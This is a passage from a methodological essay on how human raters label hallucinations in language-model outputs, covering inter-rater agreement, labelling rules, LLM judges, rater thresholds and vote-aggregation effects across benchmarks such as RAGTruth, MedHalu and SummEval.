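The raters had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. Two of them labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Two raters can agree that a response has a hallucination but mark different words, or one of them can miss a second error.

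Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. If both raters flagged about 43% of responses, 91.8% agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.83. The correction can be large when one label is much more common than the other. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, two raters agreed on 94.0% of one model's outputs with a kappa of only 0.58, and on 91.5% of another's with a kappa of 0.84.

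RAGTruth has 7,664 responses (43.1%) with at least one marked span. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same one-span rule to label responses, and acknowledges that the rule ignores how severe each span is. Under this rule, a response with one invented opening time counts the same as a response with ten contradictions.

#### True but absent from the source

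Niu and colleagues flag information that may be true but isn't in the source, such as the name of a local police officer. They give these spans an extra tag, "implicit_true", so that other researchers can leave them out. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 spans, or 13.5%.

Without these spans, the share of responses flagged would depend on how many had no other hallucination, which the paper doesn't report. If every tagged span was the only hallucination in its response, 5,736 flagged responses would remain and the rate would fall from 43.1% to 32.2%. If nearly all of them shared a response with another hallucination, the rate would stay close to 43%. For question answering, where the tag covers 28.9% of spans, the rate would be between 15% and 29%. None of these is quite a rate of factual errors, because the tag means only that the information may be true.

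How empty fields are handled affects which model looks better. Some entries in the restaurant data were blank, and models often treated a blank as "no". Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination and also tag it. Of the 1,033 overviews from each model, raters flagged 290 of GPT-4's and 272 of GPT-3.5's. But 209 of GPT-4's 354 flagged spans came from blank fields, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without these spans, GPT-4 goes from slightly worse to clearly better, because it has 145 spans left and so at most 145 flagged overviews, while GPT-3.5 still has at least 203.

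#### Spans the raters left unmarked

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a revised set of its labels. The two versions differ in 1,546 cases, and the original had no marked spans in 676 of them. Of the 3,540 added spans, 1,367 are generalisations that go beyond the source, 900 are numerical or logical inconsistencies and 621 are inferences stated as facts. If the revision covers the whole dataset and every response flagged for a marked span in the original is still flagged, the share of flagged responses would rise from 43.1% to 46.9%.

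The original raters may have missed the numerical errors. It is harder to tell whether they also missed the inferences and generalisations, since the revised labels may just reflect a lower threshold.

### Rewriting the answer instead of marking it

A rater who marks spans can skim for obvious errors and never see how the corrected text would read. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people correct the answers instead, hoping this would keep them focused. The study used 150 Chinese question-answer pairs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which up to six raters had already marked spans in each answer.

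Forty participants each corrected 15 answers in a word processor that tracked their changes, which produced four corrected versions of every answer. Half of the participants could check facts with Google and half with GPT-4o. If a participant deleted text, Liu and colleagues counted it as a hallucination. Sessions lasted about an hour on average, or four minutes per answer, and each participant received 40 yuan (about $5.50).

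Agreement on a token is the share of rater pairs who treated it the same way. It averaged 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original span labels. Rewriting also produced more flagged tokens per answer on average.

| Share of raters who must flag a token | Span labels | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Requiring all raters to flag a token, rather than half of them, removes 85% of the tokens flagged by span labelling but only 42% of those flagged by rewriting. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting helps people find more hallucinations and label them more consistently.

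The extra deletions are not necessarily extra errors. In one example, an answer names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as a director's first film and adds that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The film did win, but a different director made it. After the participant corrected the title, the sentence about the prize no longer belonged, so the participant deleted it and the whole sentence counted as hallucinated. The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have encouraged deletions.

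The comparison has other weaknesses. The span labels came from different people, who used Wikipedia instead of Google or GPT-4o, and unanimity is easier to reach among four raters than among six. The agreement of 0.462 is also strangely low, since two people tossing a coin for each token would agree half the time. Agreement could fall below half if some raters marked whole passages and others only a few words. Rewriting may well be the better method, but a fair test would randomly assign similar raters to the two methods and give them the same tools.

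### What raters may check against

When raters use only a given source, they all have the same evidence and can stop once they have checked it. Niu and colleagues made the task even easier by choosing everyday questions and keeping only three passages for each.

Questions without a source document are harder to check. Datasets of general-knowledge questions usually come with a short reference answer, often just a name, and a good response may contain much more than that. Valjakka and colleagues give a source-grounded rule (here called the reference rule) and a factual rule for this situation. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim in the response:

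- Under the reference rule, the response is hallucinated if R fails to support any c.
- Under the factual rule, it is hallucinated if R contradicts any c, or if any c is a specific claim that is false.

Their raters applied the factual rule with the reference answer as the first piece of evidence:

1. Read the question and pick out the specific claims in the response, such as names, dates and numbers.
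2. Compare each claim with the reference answer.
3. If the reference doesn't settle a claim, consult Wikipedia or search the web. An AI tool may help but cannot be the only basis for a label.
4. Flag the whole response if any claim contradicts the reference or turns out to be false.

If the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, the capital of France" passes and "Lyon" fails. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails, because an answer with a false detail fails even if its main part is correct. "I am not sure" passes because it contains no factual claim.

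In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, one rater labelled 900 responses from three small open-weight models to 300 questions. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 30.6% on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 30.3% on TriviaQA. The researchers do not offer these rates as estimates of how often models hallucinate in general. A second rater labelled 300 of the responses and agreed with the first on 271, with a kappa of 0.81.

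Agreement was higher for HalluScore. Alansari and colleagues report that its annotators had supporting evidence alongside each verified answer. Valjakka's raters had to find any further evidence themselves and may have read different pages. Nobody recorded how often they searched, so we can't tell whether searching caused their disagreements.

The choice of search tool may not matter much. In the rewriting experiment, participants with Google deleted about 3,670 tokens each and those with GPT-4o about 3,440, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prior knowledge may have mattered more. Participants from outside computer science, mostly humanities students, deleted about 4,070 tokens each, compared with about 3,250 for the computer scientists. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants from outside computer science knew more about the history and art in the questions.

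### When an automatic label uses a different rule

Many researchers skip human labels and compare responses with reference answers automatically. Valjakka and colleagues tested several of these methods on their 900 responses. The rates in this table combine all three models, and the kappas are the lowest and highest among the individual models.

| Source of the labels | Hallucination rate | Kappa with the human labels |
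|---|---|---|
| Human rater, factual rule | 44.6% | |
| GPT-5.4, reference rule | 86.4% | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, factual rule | 47.8% | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference rule | 49.1% | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual rule | 44.1% | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Entailment model (does the answer follow from the reference?) | 95.9% | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) | 29.9% | 0.35 to 0.47 |
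| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 47.1% | 0.32 to 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 nearly doubled the rate under the reference rule, presumably because it flagged true additions. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it much less, and may have let many true additions pass despite the prompt. The entailment model flagged almost everything, since a full sentence rarely follows from a one-word reference. BERTScore came close to the human rate, but only because its 146 false alarms roughly balanced its 123 misses.

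The two prompts for each judge differed in layout as well as in the rule, so Valjakka and colleagues varied these separately with GPT-5 mini. Switching from the reference rule to the factual rule in a short prompt raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71. Adding a step-by-step decision tree to the factual prompt raised it only to 0.74. In another test, removing the additional material from responses lowered the false-alarm rate under the reference rule from 53% to 23%.

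These count as errors only under the factual rule. A rater who applied the reference rule might agree with GPT-5.4. The human labels also came from a single person. The three best judges disagreed with that person on 4% to 5% of responses of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete responses of 96 tokens or more. Each response gets one label, and a longer response gives both the judge and the rater more chances to make a mistake that changes that label.

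### Claims nobody can verify

Raters can't settle some claims however long they search. Suppose they check 100 claims, confirm 70, refute 10 and can't settle the other 20. The hallucination rate is 30% if the unsettled claims count as hallucinations, 10% if they count as correct, and 12.5% if they are left out of the total.

Ji and colleagues count unverifiable sentences as hallucinations. In the English answers written without a reference document, 24.1% of sentences contradicted the raters' reference and another 32.9% were unverifiable, so the hallucination rate is 57.0%. It would be 24.1% if unverifiable sentences were excluded. The raters worked mainly from encyclopedia articles, so "unverifiable" means that the reference lacked the information. A wider search might have confirmed some of these sentences.

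Under the factual rule, Valjakka's raters flagged a specific claim if they judged it incorrect and passed a response if its specific claims were correct. The rule doesn't cover claims that nobody could confirm or refute. Invented details about obscure people are likely to be of this kind, so guidelines should give raters a separate label for such claims and a limit on how long to search.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, limited how far raters searched for evidence when labeling HELM, a dataset they built to test their hallucination detector, MIND. Raters divided passages by six models into sentences and checked each one on Wikipedia, then on Google. They marked a sentence "unverifiable" if neither Wikipedia nor the first 20 search results confirmed it. The published counts have only two classes, hallucinated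 and not hallucinated, so Su and colleagues must have either removed the unverifiable sentences or merged them into one of those classes.

### Keeping only the labels raters agree on

Two people labelled every sentence and passage in HELM, and Su and colleagues kept only the items that both people labelled the same way. They do not say how many they discarded. Between 42% and 45% of the remaining sentences were labelled as hallucinated (the paper's totals are inconsistent).

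Dropping sentences on which raters disagree catches careless mistakes, but it also removes borderline cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences, 50 are obvious hallucinations, 750 are obviously sound and 200 are borderline. Two raters label the obvious ones correctly, and each independently flags 30% of the borderline ones. Either rater alone would report a rate of 11%. They both flag 18 of the borderline sentences, both pass 98 and disagree on 84. Removing those 84 leaves 916 sentences, 68 of them labeled as hallucinations, for a rate of 7.4%.

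The effect is largest when most hallucinations are subtle. With 300 obvious hallucinations and 500 obviously sound sentences, the same filter would lower the rate only from 36% to 34.7%. The effect may be larger for newer models if their remaining errors are harder to spot.

The 116 borderline sentences that remain look as certain as the rest, although another pair of raters might have disagreed about many of them. The filtered set also has fewer hard cases, so a detector's score on it will probably overstate how well the detector would do on everything the model writes. Mu-SHROOM avoids this by recording the share of raters who marked each token, and RAGTruth's third review at least keeps the disputed responses in the dataset.

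## How a rater reaches a verdict without model help

Two raters with the same instructions, unit and source can still label an output differently, because a verdict depends on several smaller judgements and a rater can get any of them wrong. To label the first summary of the Eiffel Tower story, in which the tower "closed on Tuesday because of a strike over pay", a rater has to understand each claim, search the source for relevant passages, decide whether the wording matches, and decide whether a mismatch matters.

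| Step | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the claim | The rater takes "a strike over pay" to mean a strike over a pay cut | The rater takes "closed on Tuesday" to mean "was shut on Tuesday", which the source suggests is true |
| Search the evidence | The rater overlooks the words "in a dispute over pay" | The rater checks the day from memory |
| Match the wording | The rater rejects "strike" because the source has "walked out" | The rater treats "expects" as the same as "hoped", although the rule accepts only what must be true |
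| Decide whether a mismatch matters | The rater flags "closed" because the source has "closed to visitors" | The rater notices the wrong day but thinks it too small to count |

These steps are only a way to sort errors. Nobody in the studies below watched raters go through them in this order, and experienced raters probably do some of them at the same time.

There is a little evidence that matching a summary's wording against the source is harder than noticing that something is absent from the source. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, which add new material, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which misuse the source's own names and numbers.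 A rater has to compare the two texts closely to see an intrinsic error. Some of the disagreement may have been about which type an error belonged to, since alpha was 0.53 for whether a summary had any error.

### Why raters might flag too much or too little

When a summary seems to contradict its source, flagging it takes less time than passing it. A rater who notices "Monday" in the source and "Tuesday" in the summary can flag the summary immediately. To pass it, they would have to read on for a line that reconciles the two days, and then check every other claim. Raters who are paid per item therefore have an incentive to flag the summary without checking further.

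Incomplete searches can also cause false alarms. Suppose a rater overlooks the supporting passage for 3% of claims and flags any claim whose support they can't find. If these lapses are independent, the rater will flag 26% of responses that make ten claims, all of them correct. A rater with the same lapses who assumes that the missing passage exists will avoid these false alarms but will let invented claims through. Both accounts are conjecture. Testing them would require timing raters or varying the length of the source, which none of the experiments described here did.

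Raters may also flag an answer because they have already formed a low opinion of it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten types of error. They sometimes replaced a response with one the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters flagged these responses more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, despite instructions to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". The extra factual-error flags look like a lower threshold, since the swap should not have added factual errors on average. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression that affects their other judgements, but they did not test that mechanism separately.

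The usual explanations for why raters miss hallucinations are that fluent text sounds true, that long sources tire raters out, and that raters rely on memory. The evidence below comes close to testing only the first, though the other two are plausible.

### A warning about inaccurate answers

Guidelines often tell raters to watch for subtle errors, which could make them suspicious of everything. The closest test of this is an experiment with ordinary readers, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 507 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept 419 after discarding incomplete or suspect submissions. They had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 TruthfulQA questions: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major one. For a question about Napoleon's height, the genuine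 answer was 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor hallucination was 5 feet 4, and the major one was 7 feet 2.

Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". For a random half of participants, every answer came with a warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Participants had no source to compare the answers with, so they were judging factual accuracy, probably mostly from memory.

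| Answer | Rated inaccurate without the warning | Rated inaccurate with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Minor hallucination | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucination | 48.4% | 57.4% |

(The figures for genuine answers are what remains after subtracting "accurate" and "unsure" ratings.)

These are hit rates and false-alarm rates, so we can use them to separate skill from threshold. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 8%, whereas it would have risen to 12% or 13% if the warning had produced the extra hits only by lowering the threshold. In the signal detection model, skill rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor hallucinations and from 1.33 to 1.59 for major ones, while the threshold hardly moved. The pattern is the same if "unsure" also counts as a flag, with the flag rate rising from 27.5% to 27.9% for genuine answers and from 72.7% to 77.3% for major hallucinations.

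Perhaps the warning made people read more carefully and use knowledge they already had. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation can't help someone who lacks the knowledge, and that their participants may have been better at telling truth from falsehood than the general population. The researchers did not ask participants whether they knew the answers, because asking would have encouraged accuracy in both groups.

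This is decent evidence that a warning doesn't always produce indiscriminate flagging. It is weaker evidence about professional raters, who already know they are looking for errors and may get much stronger language than one mild sentence. Without the warning, the participants also rated only a quarter of minor hallucinations as inaccurate, so they were far from flagging every apparent inconsistency.

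Afterwards, participants chose from a list their reasons for judging answers to be hallucinated. About 71% chose "unverifiable claims", while logical errors and a lack of common sense were each chosen by about 58%. Many participants apparently held it against an answer when they couldn't confirm its claims, although nobody had given them a rule about unsupported content.

### Assertive answers

To test whether a confident tone hides errors, Hosking and colleagues instructed five language models to write in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers, who could not see the style instructions, marked whether each response had factual errors. Their guidelines asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then labelled 300 of the responses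 themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' rate fell by more than two thirds between the cautious and the assertive responses, while the researchers' rate roughly doubled. Anyone who relied on the crowd would have ranked the styles in the wrong order. For source-grounded errors, where the response misrepresented material in the prompt, the crowd's rate also fell, from 8.5% for cautious responses to 2.6% for assertive ones, while the researchers' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%.

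An assertive tone might raise raters' threshold for flagging an error, or it might make errors harder to see, and these figures can't show which. The crowd found at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive responses and at most 57% in cautious ones. Both limits assume that every flag was correct, so the real figure for cautious responses could be far lower if many of those flags were false alarms. Comparing the two sets of labels response by response would show which explanation is right, but the paper gives only the overall rates.

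The method also explains part of the gap between the crowd and the researchers. Hosking and colleagues used the most common answer among several crowd workers, so an error that only one person spotted was usually lost. The researchers knew the hypothesis when they labelled. Their percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the higher error rate they found in assertive responses could be partly chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the two groups differed in more than style.

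Complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowd workers reported factual errors in 5.1% of responses written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical ones, which Hosking and colleagues do not consider a significant difference. The researchers themselves found errors in 25.0% of the simple responses and 18.6% of the technical ones, so if anything, the crowd missed fewer errors in the technical responses.

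### Medical experts and lay raters

Medical text makes the first two steps harder, because a rater without medical training may not understand a claim or know where to check it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that specialist terms and seemingly coherent logic make medical hallucinations hard to recognise without expertise.

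Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared experts and lay raters directly in *MedHalu*. They had GPT-3.5 write deliberately wrong answers to health questions and mixed these with sound answers. The 30 experts had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and the 30 lay raters had no such background. Together they judged 500 answers in batches of 50. Three experts and three lay raters judged each batch, with two hours to do so. Each score in the table is the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed. Guessing would score 50%.

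| Questions | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthQA, written by medical experts | 84% | 75% |
| MedicationQA, consumers' questions about drugs | 73% | 61% |
| LiveQA, longer questions from consumers | 58% | 54% |

For HealthQA, the published scores also give a rough idea of the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. About 75% of HealthQA answers in the full dataset were hallucinated. If the sample had the same mix, the experts' overall accuracy of 81% means that

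0.75h + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.81

and their average of 84% means that h + (1 − f) = 1.68. The solution is a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The same calculation for lay raters, with an accuracy of 67%, gives 59% and 9%. (The experts' published precision is somewhat higher than these rates imply, so they are approximate.)

Lay raters and experts had almost equal false-alarm rates but very different hit rates, so the gap between them looks like a difference in skill. Even the best possible threshold would raise the lay raters' average to only about 78%, compared with the experts' 84%. But skill here includes looking things up. Raters were asked on the rating form to name any resource they had consulted, and the experts later told Agarwal and colleagues that they had combined their own knowledge with sites such as UpToDate and the NHS. Lay raters might close some of the gap if they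 had more time and a list of good sites.

Experts labeled LiveQA answers with only 59% accuracy. Flagging every answer without reading it would have scored about 71%, if the sample had the same mix as the full dataset. LiveQA questions average 42 words, compared with 7 or 8 in the other two sets, and many describe a personal situation.

Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, but the experts' accuracy was at most 81%, and kappa can't exceed raw agreement. Some of the intended labels are also debatable. One "hallucinated" answer about putting hydrogen peroxide in an ear with a broken eardrum is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." It counts as hallucinated because it doesn't answer the question, and medical knowledge doesn't help much in spotting that.

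### When hallucinations become rarer

The experiments so far treat a rater's threshold as fixed, but it could drift over a long project, especially if the models improve. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people widen a concept when examples of it become rare. Participants began to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare, and neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

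For one of the experiments, according to Scientific American, the team wrote hundreds of mock research proposals, which independent raters confirmed as ranging from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject innocuous ones. This task is fairly close to labelling summaries, since both involve reading a short text and deciding whether it breaks a rule. But none of the hallucination studies described here followed raters while hallucinations became rarer, so it is a conjecture that the same drift affects hallucination raters.

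If a rater's cut-off falls over time, it could hide real progress. Suppose a rater has a skill of 2 and a cut-off of 1.5, and a model hallucinates in 20% of its outputs. The rater will report a rate of 19%. The developer then improves the model until it hallucinates in 5% of outputs. With the same cut-off, the rater reports 10%. If the cut-off has fallen to 1, the rater reports 19% again.

A rater who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would move in the opposite direction. When π is the share of hallucinated outputs and d′ is skill, and the two groups of impressions have equal spread, the cut-off that minimises wrong labels is

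d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d′

For a skill of 2, this is about 1.7 when 20% of outputs are hallucinated and about 2.5 when 5% are. Raters might also drift this way without calculating anything. Someone who has just passed 50 sound outputs in a row may expect the next one to be sound and skim it. So both the direction and size of any drift are uncertain. A developer can guard against drift by having the same raters label old and new outputs together, in random order, instead of comparing this month's labels with last year's.

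### Raters' own reasons

A label alone doesn't show which step in the rater's reasoning produced it. Suppose an output says a tower "closed on Tuesday", the source says it closed earlier, and a rater marks the claim as supported. The rater may have misread the source, or may have taken the phrase to mean that the tower was still shut on Tuesday. A one-sentence explanation written with the label lets other people, and the rater later on, tell which happened.

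In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used raters' judgements of their own earlier explanations to find labelling errors. The task was natural language inference, in which a rater assumes that one statement is true and decides whether a second is true, false or neither. Those answers correspond closely to "supported", "contradicted" and "not stated". Four raters labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a sentence explaining each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

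In one pair, the first statement says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither" because the first statement gives only the lowest price. One chose "false", explaining that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, and another chose "true". A month later, the rater who had chosen "false" rejected their own explanation, although two of the others accepted it. The rater who had chosen "true" also took that answer back. Under this test, both answers count as mistakes, and "neither" is the only remaining label.

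Across the whole set, raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Removing the rest raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50. So some of the disagreement came from slips, but plenty of it survived a second look and seems to reflect real differences of reading. (The pairs came from a collection chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so ordinary material would probably have less of both.)

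"Neither" was the hardest label to settle. For this label, 153 explanations lacked approval from the rater who wrote them, from a majority of the other three raters, or from both. In 92 of these cases, the writer approved the explanation but most of the other raters did not. If the same happens with hallucination labels, unsupported content will cause more lasting disagreement than contradicted content, because one rater will think the source implies a claim and another will not.

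Self-checking has a weakness, which a reanalysis of the same data brings out. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a label into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of item j, ρᵢ is the stable tendency of rater i, and σᵢⱼₜ is a momentary slip on occasion t, from tiredness or distraction. When errors were defined as departures from the consensus, item difficulty varied most. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about 2.1 times the odds of a wrong label, while a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average had about 1.35 times the odds.

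When they instead defined an error as an answer that the rater later rejected, the result reversed. Items hardly differed, but a rater one standard deviation above average had 3.3 times the odds of rejecting their own answer. That figure is rough because there were only four raters, but it suggests that some people admit mistakes much more readily than others, so the number of "slips" depends partly on who the raters are. Some raters may also have abandoned a defensible reading after seeing the other explanations.

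Neither definition separates raters who flag too much from raters who flag too little. In the model that Chew and colleagues fitted, both kinds of rater simply have more errors.

### Seeded control cases

A researcher can check whether a rater flags too many or too few outputs by mixing in outputs whose correct label is known and counting the flags. Suppose Ines and Tom, who now follow the same rule, each label 50 hallucinated and 50 sound outputs during their ordinary work without knowing that these are controls.

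| | Hallucinated cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Skill | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Tom | 35 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Ines and Tom are equally good at telling hallucinated outputs from sound ones, but Tom needs more evidence before he flags one. If 10% of the ordinary outputs are hallucinated, Ines will report a rate of 27% and Tom 12%. They need to agree on how much evidence is enough. A third rater who flagged 35 hallucinated cases and 10 sound ones would have a skill of only 1.4, and training might help.

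With only 50 cases of each kind, Tom's 3 false alarms in 50 sound cases are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 16%. Because most real outputs are sound, this uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty in his hit rate, so it makes sense to seed more sound cases than hallucinated ones.

The usual attention checks don't measure a rater's threshold, because a rater can pass them and still have a very low or very high one. Nahar and colleagues removed participants who failed to pick a particular answer when told to, which shows only whether someone is reading. Hosking and colleagues used their mismatched responses as an attention check, and raters scored these lower than the response beside them over 97% of the time. That result didn't show that the raters' factual-error labels on mismatched responses were too harsh.

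The choice of seeds also affects the result. In the warning experiment, people who received no warning caught 48% of major hallucinations but only 25% of minor ones, so a researcher could nearly double a rater's apparent hit rate by seeding major errors instead of minor ones. Real hallucinations from the model under test are better seeds than errors written for the test. Even these will probably overstate raters' accuracy, because controls need indisputable labels, and many of the cases raters ordinarily judge are open to dispute.

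## Turning graded answers and several votes into one label

Seeded controls can show that Ines flags more readily than Tom, but they don't determine which label an output gets when she flags it and he passes it. Most benchmarks publish a single yes/no label for each output, and that label usually depends on two thresholds. If raters gave grades or scores, someone chose the point on the scale at which an output counts as hallucinated. If several raters judged the output, someone also chose how many had to flag it.

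### How many raters must flag an output

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are truly hallucinated. Three raters judge every output independently, and each flags 70% of the hallucinated outputs and 10% of the sound ones. All three will flag a given hallucinated output with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two will flag it with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The same method gives the probabilities for other vote counts and for sound outputs.

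| Raters who flag | Hallucinated outputs (of 100) | Sound outputs (of 900) | Chance that such an output is hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 44 | 24 | 64% |
| 1 | 19 | 219 | 8% |
| 0 | 3 | 656 | 0.4% |

The aggregation rule determines which rows of this table count as "hallucinated". If raters must be unanimous, only the top row counts, and the measured rate is 3.5%. A majority rule adds the second row and raises the rate to 10.4%. If any single flag is enough, the same votes give a rate of 34.1%, nearly ten times the rate under unanimity.

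Requiring a unanimous vote produces almost no false alarms but misses two thirds of the hallucinations. The single-flag rule catches 97 of the 100 hallucinations, but about 244 of the 341 outputs it labels as hallucinated are sound. The majority rate is close to the true 10% mostly by luck, because 22 missed hallucinations roughly cancel 25 false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were hallucinated, the same raters using majority vote would report a rate of 3.6% instead of 1%.

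The rate also depends on the number of raters. With five such raters, the single-flag rate rises to 46.8% and the unanimous rate falls to 1.7%, while the majority rate moves only to 9.1%. A team that added two raters and kept the single-flag rule could mistakenly think its model had got worse. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues) reports that datasets of this kind most often have three judgements per summary, although some earlier work found that high agreement takes as many as eight.

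With an even number of raters, the rule must also cover ties. *TrueTeacher* (2023) averages raters' scores between 0 and 1 and treats a summary as consistent only if the average is above 0.5. If the scores were yes/no votes, an even split would average exactly 0.5 and count as a hallucination.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The table assumes that raters make mistakes independently. But raters read the same text, and a detail that one overlooks is often easy for the others to overlook. Chew and colleagues' reanalysis suggests the same, since disagreement with the consensus depended more on the item than on the rater.

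If all three raters always give the same answer, every rule produces a rate of 16.0%, the same as one rater alone. In the middle column below, the raters give the same answer on a random half of the outputs and answer independently on the rest.

| | Independent raters | Same answer on half the outputs | Same answer always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single flag | 34.1% | 25.1% | 16.0% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
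| Unanimity | 3.5% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Sound outputs flagged by majority (of 900) | 25 | 58 | 90 |
| Kappa between two raters | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1 |

When raters make the same mistakes, the three rules give more similar results, but most of the benefit of having several raters is lost. In the middle column, the majority vote's false alarms more than double, and it catches slightly fewer hallucinations. Kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.62, so a reader who judged the labels by agreement would choose the less accurate set.

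Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help with this. Raters with different knowledge or better search tools might. Seeded controls would at least show which errors everybody misses.

### Where a score stops counting as sound

SummEval is a widely used collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries, 16 for each of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the article. *SummEval* (2020) asked raters to consider whether a summary reproduces the facts accurately and "does not make up untrue information". A rater might therefore reasonably give a 5 to a summary that adds a true fact not found in the article. A 4 could mean either one small error or a slight doubt.

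*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) objects to such scales for this reason. In a similar collection of dialogue summaries, three raters' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, and the paper attributes the disagreement partly to the difficulty of interpreting the gaps between scores. It prefers to ask whether a summary has an inconsistency. The criticism is fair, but a yes/no question still requires a cutoff, which each rater then sets privately.

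Four invented sets of expert scores show how much the conversion matters.

| Expert scores | All three must give 5 | At least two must give 5 | Average must be at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 5, 5, 4 | Hallucinated | Sound | Sound |
| 5, 5, 1 | Hallucinated | Sound | Hallucinated |
| 4, 4, 4 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Sound |
| **Rate** | **75%** | **25%** | **25%** |

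The two looser rules give the same rate but flag different summaries. A summary can pass one rule even if an expert found something badly wrong with it, and the other even if three experts all had a small reservation.

*TRUE* (2022), which converts 11 datasets to yes/no labels, applies the strict rule to SummEval. It counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and 18.4% of the summaries fail. This is the single-flag rule, with any score below 5 as a flag. It does not use the crowd workers' scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) also prefers the experts' scores, because the experts received new instructions after a first round and then agreed more closely, while the crowd's average scores seemed only weakly related to the experts'.

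Laban and colleagues describe the same rule for their own benchmark, where a summary is consistent if all three annotators gave it a 5. Yet they report that 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, a hallucination rate of 9.4%, which is about half the other figure.

Their version has 1,700 summaries, while *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives the size of the full benchmark as 1,600, as *TRUE* does. The extra hundred can't explain the gap, because a rate of 18.4% means about 294 inconsistent summaries among 1,600, and adding a hundred consistent ones would only lower the rate to 17.3%. The two collections also report identical shares of consistent summaries for two other datasets, so the difference seems specific to SummEval. One of the teams may have applied a looser rule than the one it describes, or started from different scores, but we can't tell which from the published rules.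 Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, took their SummEval data directly from Laban's benchmark, so any mistake there would also be in theirs.

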